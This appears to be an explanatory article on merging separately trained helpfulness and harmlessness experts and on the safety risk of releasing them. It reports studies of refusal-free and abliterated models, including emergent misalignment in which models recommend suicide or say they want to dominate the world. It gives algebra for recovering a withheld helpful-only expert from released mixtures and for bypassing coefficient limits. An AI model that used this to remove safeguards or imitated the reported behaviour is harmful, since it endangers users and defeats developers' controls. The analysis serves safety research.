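# The risk of releasing separate helpfulness and harmlessness experts for users to merge

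## What are single-objective experts, and how does a user merge them?

A language model is a large neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Model merging combines the parameters of two or more models into a new one, usually by averaging them. Since 2023, several research groups have studied merging as a way to personalize chatbots. A designer trains one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and each user chooses how much of each copy goes into the model they use. This is cheap and flexible, but it also creates a copy fine-tuned only for helpfulness, and the scheme's safety depends heavily on who holds that copy.

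### Fine-tuning on preferences

To build a chatbot, developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, so that it learns to continue text plausibly. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This is often preference data, where each example contains a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the answer an annotator preferred.

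The usual way to learn from such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two parts. Developers first train a reward model to score answers in line with the annotators' choices. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scores are commonly related to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a much higher score for y₁ gives a probability near 1. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the second part as maximizing the reward minus a penalty,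 scaled by a constant β, for moving away from the model as it was before this training. It also builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of compute, and the new copy takes up as much space as the old one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes a layer's original parameters W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change. For an input u, the layer then computes W₀u + (α/r)·BAu, where r is the rank of the matrices and α is a scaling constant. A and B are stored in a small file called an adapter, which anyone with the original model can add to it and run. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) points out that storing many variants of a model this way takes little space.

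*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential project at Anthropic, collected separate preference datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance with text-based tasks and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or assisting with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which gave the developers examples to train against. The two qualities conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to rank the worse reply higher. Reward models trained on a mixture of both datasets could handle both.

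To make single-objective experts, a developer copies one starting model and fine-tunes each copy on a single objective. An ordinary assistant instead learns from helpfulness and harmlessness data together. The developer can release each expert as a full model or as an adapter.

### The Rewarded Soups recipe

A developer can set a particular balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by combining the two rewards before training. The developer scores every answer with, for example, 0.7 times its helpfulness plus 0.3 times its harmlessness, and trains one model on the sum. This is the standard form of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Training fixes the balance, so a user who prefers equal weights needs a new training run. Small differences in preference can change the best solution considerably, so a developer who hopes to suit everybody needs many training runs with closely spaced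 weights.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) averaged model parameters instead of rewards. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier technique that averages several versions of a model fine-tuned for the same task to get one better version. A rewarded soup combines models trained for different goals. The designer trains a separate copy of one starting model on each reward, so two rewards give two experts. The runs don't need to communicate with each other, and no further training follows them.

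What remains is arithmetic. For a helpfulness expert with parameters θ_help and a harmlessness expert with parameters θ_harm (the harmless one, despite the abbreviation), the mixture is

θ(λ) = λ·θ_help + (1−λ)·θ_harm, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The number λ is the mixing coefficient. The formula applies to every parameter separately: if some parameter has the value 0.30 in the helpfulness expert and 0.10 in the harmlessness expert, then at λ = 0.75 it has the value 0.25 in the mixture. With N experts the general form is

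θ = Σᵢ λᵢ·θᵢ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1.

The same sum works on parameter changes. If θ₀ is the starting model and the experts differ from it by Δ_help and Δ_harm, the mixture equals θ₀ + λ·Δ_help + (1−λ)·Δ_harm, so a person with the starting model and both adapters can compute it. At λ = 1 the harmlessness term is zero and the mixture is the helpfulness expert.

The last step is to choose the coefficients. Rame and colleagues try a range of values, score each mixture on held-out examples by whatever the user cares about, and keep the best. If the user's preference is already known as a pair of shares, the designer can instead set λ to match. Both strategies came close to the optimum in their image-captioning test. The mixture is a single network that runs no slower than either expert.

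### Why averaging parameters works at all

Neural networks are highly non-linear, so there is no general reason to expect the average of two working networks to work. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on two working hypotheses, which they support with experiments but can prove only in simplified settings.

The first is linear mode connectivity. Write Rₖ(θ) for the average score that a model with parameters θ earns on reward k. The hypothesis is that for every permitted choice of coefficients and for every reward k,

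Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢ·θᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ·Rₖ(θᵢ).

A mixture scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the experts' scores, weighted by each expert's share of the mixture. If one expert earns 8 for helpfulness and the other earns 4, an even mixture should earn at least 6.

The experts satisfy this condition mainly because they start from the same pre-trained model. Networks trained from scratch do not satisfy it, whereas pre-training keeps later fine-tuned copies close together. *Model Merging* (2026) attributes this partly to pre-training having already fixed the configuration of the neurons, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that tightens as the distance between the two sets of parameters shrinks. A linear approximation of each expert's output around the mixture shows why closeness matters. The helpfulness expert's parameters differ from the mixture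 by (1−λ)(θ_help − θ_harm), and the harmlessness expert's by −λ(θ_help − θ_harm), so the linear terms cancel when the outputs are averaged with weights λ and 1−λ. The remaining error is on the order of the squared distance between the experts. Mixing the parameters of nearby experts therefore gives almost the same output as running both and mixing their predictions, with half the compute.

The condition is not guaranteed. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) warns that "not all models can be mixed" and lists fine-tuning on different rewards among the few known cases where the condition holds. Long training runs could push experts too far apart to mix well, so Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs on news summarization and image captioning. The mixtures still performed well.

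Their second hypothesis is Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other attainable model improves one reward without giving up some of another, and the Pareto front is the collection of all such models. The hypothesis states that the set

{Σᵢ λᵢ·θᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1}

is a Pareto coverage set of the rewards R₁, …, R_N, meaning that for every best available trade-off there is some mixture that achieves it. It follows that any user whose taste is itself a weighted sum of the rewards has an optimal mixture somewhere in the set. This is a stronger claim than the first, since mixtures could beat the straight-line average and still fall short of what direct training would reach.

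How far short they might fall depends on how differently the two rewards respond to the parameters. Rame and colleagues derive a bound for the case where each reward is a quadratic function that peaks at its own expert. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, and suppose each expert beats the other by the same margin on its own reward. For a user who values both rewards equally, the loss is at most [(M−1)/(2(M+1))]² times that margin. The bound is zero when M = 1, under 3 percent of the margin when M = 2, and about 17 percent when M = 10.

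### What designers gain, and where the method weakens

With two rewards, a developer needs only two training runs instead of one per preference, and users adjust λ to reach the balances in between. Rame and colleagues tested how much quality this approach loses. They took LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that already followed instructions, and fine-tuned adapters to summarize text under two rewards, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They compared the front from merging these adapters with the front from multi-objective training at several fixed balances. They measured hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news, merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for multi-objective training, about 8 percent worse. On Reddit posts, it scored 1.176 against 1.186, slightly better. Merging thus performed nearly as well with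 far less computation, and when they averaged over users with all possible balances between two rewards, multi-objective training needed many more than two runs to match it.

Merging works less well when the rewards conflict sharply. Rame and colleagues found that soups gained most over multi-objective training when the rewards were similar. In an image-generation experiment, performance dropped when they added a reward for "not safe for work" content that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that fully antagonistic rewards would probably give poorer results because the experts would be further apart. Helpfulness and harmlessness are at least partly antagonistic on the prompts that matter for safety, so the summarization figures may not carry over.

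The 2023 paper did not test a helpfulness expert with a harmlessness expert either. Its assistant experiments used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the rewards came from up to four reward models by the open-source project OpenAssistant. All four scored answers on whether they were adequate to the question, and none scored harmlessness. The experts differed because the reward models had different architectures and training procedures.

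Other work has applied merging to helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues built "DPO soups" as a baseline for their own method. They trained one model on helpfulness preferences and one on harmlessness preferences, both from the BeaverTails dataset, which labels the two qualities separately, and then interpolated between the two models' parameters. *Bone Soups* (2025) uses separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models trained on Anthropic's data, with a third for humour. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a merge of a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert among its baselines, on three open-weight models of between three and eight billion parameters. Tsoi and Dönmez tried a more cautious variant on the same kind of data, merging only neighbouring models that had each trained on a blend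 of the two objectives. Merging filled the gaps between trained models with little compute, but even in this variant it did not reliably match a model trained directly for the target balance.

### Soups for individual users

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the version of the idea most plainly built around the individual. It defines six preferences in three opposed pairs: answers for a primary-school pupil or for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. The researchers used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. They trained one LoRA expert per preference on Tulu-7B, an instruction-following model, and then summed the parameters of whichever experts a user wanted, "on the fly". Choosing one preference from each pair gives eight combinations, all of which the six experts cover. When the researchers added two more styles, sassy and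 sarcastic, they had to train only two more experts, while the rival method had to retrain on all sixteen combinations. In general, the amount of training grows linearly with the number of preferences instead of exponentially.

With GPT-4 as the judge, Personalized Soups had the highest average win rate of the six methods compared, at 55.2 percent. Human judges put it second, at 55.3 percent, behind a single model trained on all the combinations of preferences through prompts, at 58.7 percent. Harmlessness was not one of the six preferences. The paper is relevant here for its idea that the user decides. Jang and colleagues describe their framework as "essentially giving control to the user".

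### Hosted and user-side merging

The formula works the same no matter who computes the sum. In hosted merging, the designer keeps the experts on its own servers. The user states a preference or moves a slider, the server builds the mixture, and the user sees only the mixture's outputs. The designer can therefore refuse any setting it considers unsafe, such as one that gives harmlessness too little weight.

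In user-side merging, the user downloads the experts and merges them on their own machine. Liang and colleagues, whose method similarly adds and subtracts parameters, report that this step takes seconds and needs no retraining or graphics processor. The user can also work offline, keep their preferences private and add experts from other sources. Rame and colleagues looked forward to open-source personalized models that people would combine continuously. They also endorsed "personalization within bounds" and suggested that the bounds might come from "weights fine-tuned on diverse and carefully inspected rewards", which places the safeguard in the experts themselves.

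When users merge the experts themselves, everyone who receives the files gets the helpfulness-only expert, a complete working model that may answer harmful requests. Anyone who can run that expert alone can bypass any limit the designer places on the merging weight λ.

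## Is the helpful-only expert an unaligned model?

Users can run the helpfulness expert alone, and how much this matters depends on how it responds to harmful requests. Calling it an unaligned model is not specific enough, because the phrase can mean three different things.

Calling the helpful-only expert "unaligned" could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the developer fine-tuned it only on helpfulness preferences, which is true of every helpfulness expert by definition. A stronger claim is that the expert complies with harmful requests that an ordinary assistant would refuse, such as a request for working malware. The strongest claim is that it is broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives malicious or dangerous answers even to people who asked for nothing harmful. Training on helpfulness alone doesn't guarantee that either of the stronger claims is true.

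The term "helpful-only" makes it easy to confuse a helpfulness expert with a model trained to comply with harmful requests. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) uses the term for models that "never refuse user queries". Developers often produce such models by deliberately rewarding answers to harmful requests, so "compliance-trained" is a better name for them. The developer of a helpfulness expert for merging optimizes it for helpfulness and leaves harmlessness out. Whether that expert complies with everything depends mostly on the starting model and the prompts in the helpfulness data.

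### Anthropic's 2022 experiments

The best-known evidence that helpfulness training alone produces a compliant model comes from Bai and colleagues. They used RLHF to train chat models of up to 52 billion parameters, some on helpfulness alone and some on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo scores. The helpful-only models were "far easier to red-team", meaning that people trying to provoke harmful output succeeded much more easily. The models trained on both objectives were also very helpful, and much less harmful.

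This result doesn't carry over to every helpfulness expert, because the starting model had very little safety training to lose. The researchers had tuned a pre-trained language model to behave as if its prompt contained sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It performed about as well as an untuned model given those dialogues. The researchers had not yet trained it on preferences about harmful requests.

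The helpfulness data probably didn't teach it to comply with attacks either, at least not directly. Across the project, crowdworkers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, and their deliberate attacks went into the red-teaming set. Another experiment in the same work suggests that harmful prompts were unusual in the helpfulness set. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts, then measured how far the activations on other prompts were from these. A randomly chosen red-teaming prompt was farther away than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt about 85 percent of the time, although the method was given no harmful examples.

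So these models became easy to attack without much training on answering attacks. Training them to be useful on ordinary requests was apparently enough, given a starting model that rarely refused.

### What a helpfulness reward model rewards

The reward signal gives some reason to think that helpfulness training could remove refusals a model already has. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness reward models ranked answers to red-teaming prompts much worse than chance. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) have since broken this failure down by type of test in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*.

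They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, covering six architectures, three training objectives and three random seeds. They then checked whether each model scored the better answer in a pair higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracies on four of the safety tests, in percent, were:

| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
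|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests, refusal is better | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| XSTest, refusal is better | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, answering is better | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound unsafe. The helpfulness reward models did well on the safe requests because they scored answers above refusals almost everywhere. For the same reason, they were right on only 0.2 percent of the unsafe requests, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Since they preferred the compliant answer in nearly every unsafe pair, training a language model to maximize their scores would push it towards answering unsafe requests.

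The conflict also appears inside the networks. Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the neurons most active on each objective's data were common to both objectives, compared with 30 percent for a random selection. Disabling the shared neurons in a reward model trained on both objectives lowered its scores by 10 percentage points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Disabling the neurons specific to helpfulness lowered each score by less than one point. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the model trained on both, the two sources tended to move its safety scores in opposite directions. Since both objectives use many of the same neurons, helpfulness training seems unlikely to leave harmlessness unchanged.

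The experiment covers only small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which score text rather than write it. A reward model also doesn't directly influence responses to prompts that never appear in training, so if the helpfulness data contains no dangerous requests, the 0.2 percent may never have any effect.

### What deliberate compliance training does

Zhao and Dong used what they call a relatively simple recipe to train refusals out of safety-trained open-weight models. On 100 requests covering the main categories of misuse, the original Qwen3-32B refused 89 percent and their version, Jinx, refused none. The loss of ability was modest. Accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.6 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 87.1 to 80.1 percent on a set of mathematics problems.

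*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a comparable model, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI's researchers built for their experiments. They filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its post-training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer every query. Fine-tuning an expert on ordinary helpfulness preferences includes no equivalent of that last step.

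The step may matter a great deal. The same researchers used a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that the company had trained without safety data, and it still refused requests in some domains. In those domains, it was often easier to jailbreak (that is, to get past its refusals with a cleverly worded prompt) than the ordinary o3-mini.

In 2026, researchers in two fellowship programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows, studied the behaviour of helpful-only models more systematically. The models they tested included Jinx 32B, helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and a Qwen3.5 model whose refusals had been removed by abliteration, a technique that deletes a direction associated with refusal from a model's parameters. Most of these models complied with almost every request in StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5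 sometimes refused, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did too, to some extent.

Some of the compliance was also shallow. When a user questioned a harmful answer, Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often replied that it had been inappropriate. The researchers also used a system prompt, the standing instruction that a deployer places before the conversation, to tell the models to refuse harmful requests. But the models generally kept helping with them, although they could follow other system prompts. A deployer therefore can't rely on a system prompt to restore such a model's refusals.

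Jinx also kept some behaviors of the Qwen model it was built on. In one test with reasoning switched on, 55 percent of its replies to questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party were either refusals or answers that used the party's framing, compared with zero percent for the helpful-only Opus 4.5. Even training aimed at refusals can leave much of the starting model's behavior in place.

### Misconduct on harmless questions

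Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it malicious on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training a model to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for help making a bomb, might have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment in the helpful-only GPT-4o with 44 prompts, most of them seemingly innocent. They found that 7 percent of the model's answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Around half of those answers recommended suicide, with detailed instructions, in response to a benign question about a problem in the user's life. Most of the rest were unsolicited insults and reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers concluded that the misalignment was confined to a few narrow areas. That is a fair reading, but an assistant that recommends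 suicide to a troubled user is dangerous even if its misalignment is narrow.

The 2026 fellowship study found large differences between models. Jinx was often egregiously misaligned on a short set of open-ended questions. It suggested crimes to users and wrote that it wanted to dominate the world. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and when it was, it usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better.

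To find the cause, the same researchers trained their own models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models showed some misalignment, which generally grew with training and also varied with the source of the compliance examples. As a control, the researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of benign data in place of the harmful examples. Harmful compliance stayed low, and they saw no egregious misalignment. This control is the most useful result for judging a merging scheme, because a helpfulness expert trained on ordinary requests is much more like the control than like Jinx.

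Conversely, a model can readily comply with harmful requests and otherwise behave quite normally. When the researchers added training on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character, their models still complied but showed much less misalignment elsewhere.

A model can pass all these tests and still misbehave in another setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models trained on insecure code under a system prompt telling them they were malicious. These models gave fewer misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the misalignment returned under system prompts that evoked the training setting, such as one saying that the model writes insecure code. The fellowship researchers looked for similar triggers in their character-trained models and found only a small increase in misalignment after harmful exchanges, but they can't rule out triggers they didn't try.

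### What determines whether an expert refuses

The training objective itself explains much of this variation, because its penalty, scaled by β, holds the expert near the starting model. Suppose for simplicity that a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and that the reward model scores compliance higher by Δr. The objective is then at its maximum when

odds of complying after training = odds before training × exp(Δr/β).

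DPO has the same optimum. If a starting model refuses 99 times in 100, its odds of complying are 1 to 99. If the reward model implies that annotators would prefer the compliant answer three times out of four, Δr is ln 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.1, the odds of complying after training are about 600 to 1. With β = 1, they are 3 to 99, and the model still refuses 97 percent of the time. The same starting model and preferences can therefore produce an expert that almost always complies or one that almost always refuses, depending on β.

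Real training runs usually stop before they reach the optimum, so their length also matters. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model, so an expert with a higher helpfulness score has typically moved further from its starting behaviour. They also set the penalty constant to just 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, which let their models move far from the starting point. A short run with a strong penalty would keep much more of whatever refusals the starting model had.

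The formula applies only to prompts that appear in training, so it matters whether the helpfulness data includes harmful ones. In Anthropic's data, most of the attacks are in the separate harmlessness set. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), by contrast, crowdworkers labelled the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and every round after the first included red-teaming. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also separates the two judgements and fits an independent preference model to each. A clear, detailed answer to a dangerous request can therefore be preferred for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. A developer who trains an expert on the helpfulness labels alone discards the labels that would have penalised that answer. Zhou and colleagues' DPO soups used BeaverTails, a dataset of the same kind, so their helpfulness expert may be closer to a compliance-trained model than its description suggests.

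Whether the expert refuses harmful requests also depends on how annotators judged the answers to harmful prompts in its training data. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. An annotator who thinks a good assistant would turn down a request for poison may mark the refusal as more helpful, and that example then teaches the expert to refuse. Another annotator may prefer the answer that gives the recipe. A developer therefore can't rely on a dataset's "helpfulness" label and has to check which answers to the harmful prompts were preferred.

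Capability determines how much damage a compliant expert could do, and it can also distort measurements of refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested an untuned model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. The model appeared to refuse every prompt, but an automated judge rated 96.2 percent of the refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of benign prompts. It avoided harmful content largely because it could hardly write Hausa.

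This kind of weakness offers no lasting protection, because a more capable successor trained the same way could start to comply. Zhao and Dong defended the release of Jinx in August 2025 partly by arguing that open-weight models were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks. That argument holds only for models of that level, so a developer who publishes a stronger expert has to make the case again.

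### A raw pre-trained start and a safety-trained start

The claim that recipients get an unaligned model is most plausible when a developer fine-tunes one copy of a raw pre-trained model on ordinary helpfulness preferences. The copy has no safety training to inherit, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the expert will be easy to misuse.

Even so, it isn't certain. The fellowship researchers also trained some open-source pre-trained models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. The models learned to follow instructions on other topics too, but some of them often refused harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to refuse anything. A likely explanation is that recent pre-training text contains many conversations with safety-trained chatbots, so a model learning to act as an assistant picks up refusals as part of the role. Bai and colleagues' models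 from 2022 would have seen little text of that kind.

Developers can also strengthen this tendency on purpose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested pre-trained models before any fine-tuning and found that attacks on an ordinary model succeeded 9.89 percent of the time. Building regular reflections on safety into pre-training cut this to 2.92 percent, and a variant of the method reached 1.01 percent. The 9.89 percent is only weak evidence that the ordinary model is safe, since an unhelpful pre-trained model can fail to produce harmful text for the same reason as the model in the Hausa test. Fine-tuning for helpfulness would remove that obstacle.

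Misalignment is a greater risk if the helpfulness data also rewards compliance with harmful requests. When the fellowship researchers trained pre-trained models directly on such compliance, they often saw more emergent misalignment than when they started from safety-trained assistants. An expert is therefore most likely to be unaligned in every sense if it is trained from a pre-trained model on data that rewards harmful compliance.

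Now suppose the developer starts from a safety-trained chat model that, like Qwen3-32B, refuses about nine in ten harmful requests. If the helpfulness data is ordinary and the training run is short, the fellowship study's benign controls suggest that most of the refusals will remain. The resulting helpfulness expert is probably somewhat easier to misuse than the original model, but calling it unaligned would be an exaggeration.

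However, Wang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and others which found that fine-tuning even on benign data can weaken a model's guardrails. Wang and colleagues' own helpful-only GPT-4o gave up to three times as many misaligned answers after further training on some benign human-written datasets, although it started without a full set of refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also warns that safety added only at the instruction-tuning stage gives "a false sense of safety". How well refusals survive fine-tuning probably depends on how deeply the original developer trained them in, and someone fine-tuning a downloaded model usually can't see that.

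If the helpfulness data contains harmful prompts and rewards answering them, starting from a safety-trained model offers much less protection. Jinx was built from safety-trained models, and its refusals of misuse requests fell to nearly zero at every size. A developer can test how unaligned a given expert is by running it alone, at λ = 1, on harmful requests. The test should include altered system prompts, and someone should read the answers as well as count the refusals.

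## Why does a limit on the mixing coefficients fail once users hold the files?

A designer who worries about the helpfulness expert might release both experts but rule out the riskiest blends, for instance by capping the helpfulness expert's share at half. This limit, or clamp, on the mixing coefficients works as long as the designer does the merging, but once users have the files, they can get around it. Withholding the helpfulness expert often doesn't help either, because users can recover it from the mixtures with simple algebra.

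### The clamp is a check in the merging program

With two experts, a mixture is θ(λ) = λ·θ_help + (1−λ)·θ_harm, and a clamp is a set of permitted values such as

Λ = {λ : 0 ≤ λ ≤ 0.5}.

With N experts, the designer can require a minimum share for harmlessness instead:

Λ = {(λ₁, …, λ_N) : every λᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1, λ_harm ≥ 0.5}.

*SLIM* (2026), which describes a method for finding good coefficients, also uses Λ for the "general feasible set of merging coefficients" and separate symbols for the experts' parameters. The formula for a mixture works for any number λ, so the permitted set is an extra condition that somebody has to check.

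In a toy example, the two experts have two parameters each, θ_help = (4, 0) and θ_harm = (0, 2). A user asks for λ = 0.8, but the merging program checks this against a limit of 0.5, lowers it to 0.5 and computes (2, 1). Without the check, it would compute (3.2, 0.4). The experts' parameters are the same in both cases, and neither file contains any record of the limit.

In hosted merging, the comparison runs on the designer's computer, where the user can't edit it, and the experts stay there too. The user can send the mixture any text, but this can't change λ. They may still find a prompt that gets past the mixture's refusals, but that is a weakness of the mixture rather than the clamp.

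In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) built a personalization scheme that relies on this kind of control, although it uses written instructions instead of coefficients. They trained a model to follow descriptions of what it may and may not produce, such as a game studio's rules that allow violent scenes but not severed limbs. An authorized person at the studio submits the rules, the provider reviews them and makes any necessary changes, and other users get only the model with the approved rules built in. They specify that the adjustable model is "never" exposed directly to end users, since a malicious user could give it unethical rules.

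Even if every user obeyed the limit, it would restrict only the proportions of the mixture, and the same proportions can suit one prompt and not another. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) points out that a safe prompt may benefit from a larger share of helpfulness, while a risky prompt needs more harmlessness. For one fixed preference on an assistant dataset, choosing the best coefficients separately for each prompt raised the combined score by 7.3 percent. A designer therefore can't assume that λ ≤ 0.5 guarantees safe answers, and has to test the permitted mixtures.

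When users merge the files themselves, the check that enforces the limit runs on their own machines, so it is only a default setting. They can delete it, use a different merging program or compute the weighted sum themselves. They can also choose coefficients below 0 or above 1. *Merge and Guide* (2025) notes that ordinary merging constrains the coefficients to be nonnegative, and that negative ones reach models outside the original range. In the toy example, λ = 1.5 gives 1.5·(4, 0) − 0.5·(0, 2) = (6, −1), which is farther from the harmlessness expert than the helpfulness expert is. It would take experiments to find out whether real models still work at such values.

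### Releasing both experts

If the designer releases both experts, users can run the helpfulness expert without merging anything, because it is one of the two files. A limit that forbids λ = 1 only stops them from computing a file they already have. If the experts are adapters, users can load the helpfulness adapter and leave out the harmlessness one.

A user with both experts can also combine them without merging their parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs several experts side by side and combines their predictions for each next word or word fragment. The most common version raises each expert's predicted probability to the power of its coefficient and multiplies the results. The coefficients must sum to one, but some can be negative, which steers the output against an objective. A clamp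 in a merging program doesn't affect this method because the user never runs that program.

A skilled user could still copy the experts if the designer encrypted them and had the program decrypt them only for permitted settings. The program would need the key, and the decrypted parameters would be in the computer's memory during the merge. Hardware that hides its memory from the machine's owner would make copying harder, but the designer would then be keeping control of the experts, much as in hosted merging.

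### Releasing two permitted mixtures

A more careful designer might keep both experts back and publish two finished mixtures, perhaps a "balanced" model at λ = 0.5 and a "cautious" one at λ = 0.3. Both respect the clamp. With the toy experts they are

θ(0.5) = 0.5·(4, 0) + 0.5·(0, 2) = (2, 1)

θ(0.3) = 0.3·(4, 0) + 0.7·(0, 2) = (1.2, 1.4).

Suppose a recipient has only these two models and knows their coefficients. All mixtures of the two experts lie on a straight line, and two points determine that line. Going from the cautious model at λ = 0.3 to the balanced model at λ = 0.5 changes the parameters by (0.8, −0.4). The helpfulness expert, at λ = 1, is 2.5 of these steps beyond the balanced model, so the recipient can recover it as (2, 1) + 2.5·(0.8, −0.4) = (4, 0). The harmlessness expert, at λ = 0, is 1.5 steps back from the cautious model, which gives (1.2, 1.4) − 1.5·(0.8, −0.4) = (0,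 2).

For any two mixtures with different coefficients a and b, the formulas are

θ_help = [(1−b)·θ(a) − (1−a)·θ(b)] / (a−b)

θ_harm = [a·θ(b) − b·θ(a)] / (a−b).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the first becomes 3.5·θ(0.5) − 2.5·θ(0.3). The calculation treats each parameter separately and needs no training or data, so it works for a model of any size.

Tightening the limit doesn't prevent this unless it permits only a single value, which leaves users no choice of mixture. Any wider range contains two different mixtures, from which users can calculate both experts.

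The sum 3.5·θ(0.5) − 2.5·θ(0.3) has a negative coefficient, but it exactly equals a model that the designer trained, so the result works as well as that model did on the designer's own computer. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary parameter merging failed when they used negative coefficients to steer against an objective, but they were trying to extrapolate beyond the trained experts. The recovery here also doesn't depend on how well the models in between perform.

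### Releasing one mixture and the harmlessness expert

Withholding only the helpfulness expert might seem a natural compromise, since it is the component that worries people. The designer publishes the harmlessness expert and one balanced mixture. But the harmlessness expert is itself a point on the line, at λ = 0, so the recipient has two points again. Setting b = 0 in the formula gives

θ_help = [θ(a) − (1−a)·θ_harm] / a.

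For the balanced toy model, this is 2·(2, 1) − (0, 2) = (4, 0). The recipient subtracts the harmlessness expert's share from the mixture and scales up what remains.

The same calculation works for a mixture that contains little of the helpfulness expert. At λ = 0.1, the toy mixture is (0.4, 1.8). Subtracting 0.9·(0, 2) leaves (0.4, 0), and dividing by 0.1 gives the helpfulness expert, (4, 0). Keeping the helpfulness expert's share small may make the released mixture safer to use, but someone who also has the harmlessness expert can still recover the helpfulness expert.

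### Releasing a single mixture

If the designer releases one mixture and nothing else from the same pair of experts, a recipient cannot use algebra to recover the experts. A recipient who has (2, 1) and knows that λ = 0.5 can conclude only that the two experts average to (2, 1). They could be (4, 0) and (0, 2), or (3, 5) and (1, −3), or two identical copies of (2, 1). Any guess about one expert can be paired with a second expert that gives the same mixture, so the recipient cannot tell from the file which pair is the true one.

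Having the starting model as well doesn't change this. Suppose the toy starting model is (1, 1). The recipient can subtract it from the mixture to find the total effect of the fine-tuning, (1, 0), then strengthen or weaken that effect. Every model they can reach this way has 1 as its second parameter. The experts have 0 and 2 there, so the recipient can't reach either one. They can scale the two kinds of fine-tuning up or down together, but can't separate them.

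The way the designer stores the mixture can undo this protection. A designer can combine two adapters exactly by placing their B and A matrices side by side:

λ·B_help·A_help + (1−λ)·B_harm·A_harm = [λ·B_help, (1−λ)·B_harm] · [A_help ; A_harm],

where the semicolon means that A_help is stacked on top of A_harm. The file on the right is a single adapter for a single mixture, but it still contains each expert's matrices as a separate block, and anyone who splits the blocks has both experts. A designer who relies on releasing one mixture should multiply everything out and publish the finished parameters.

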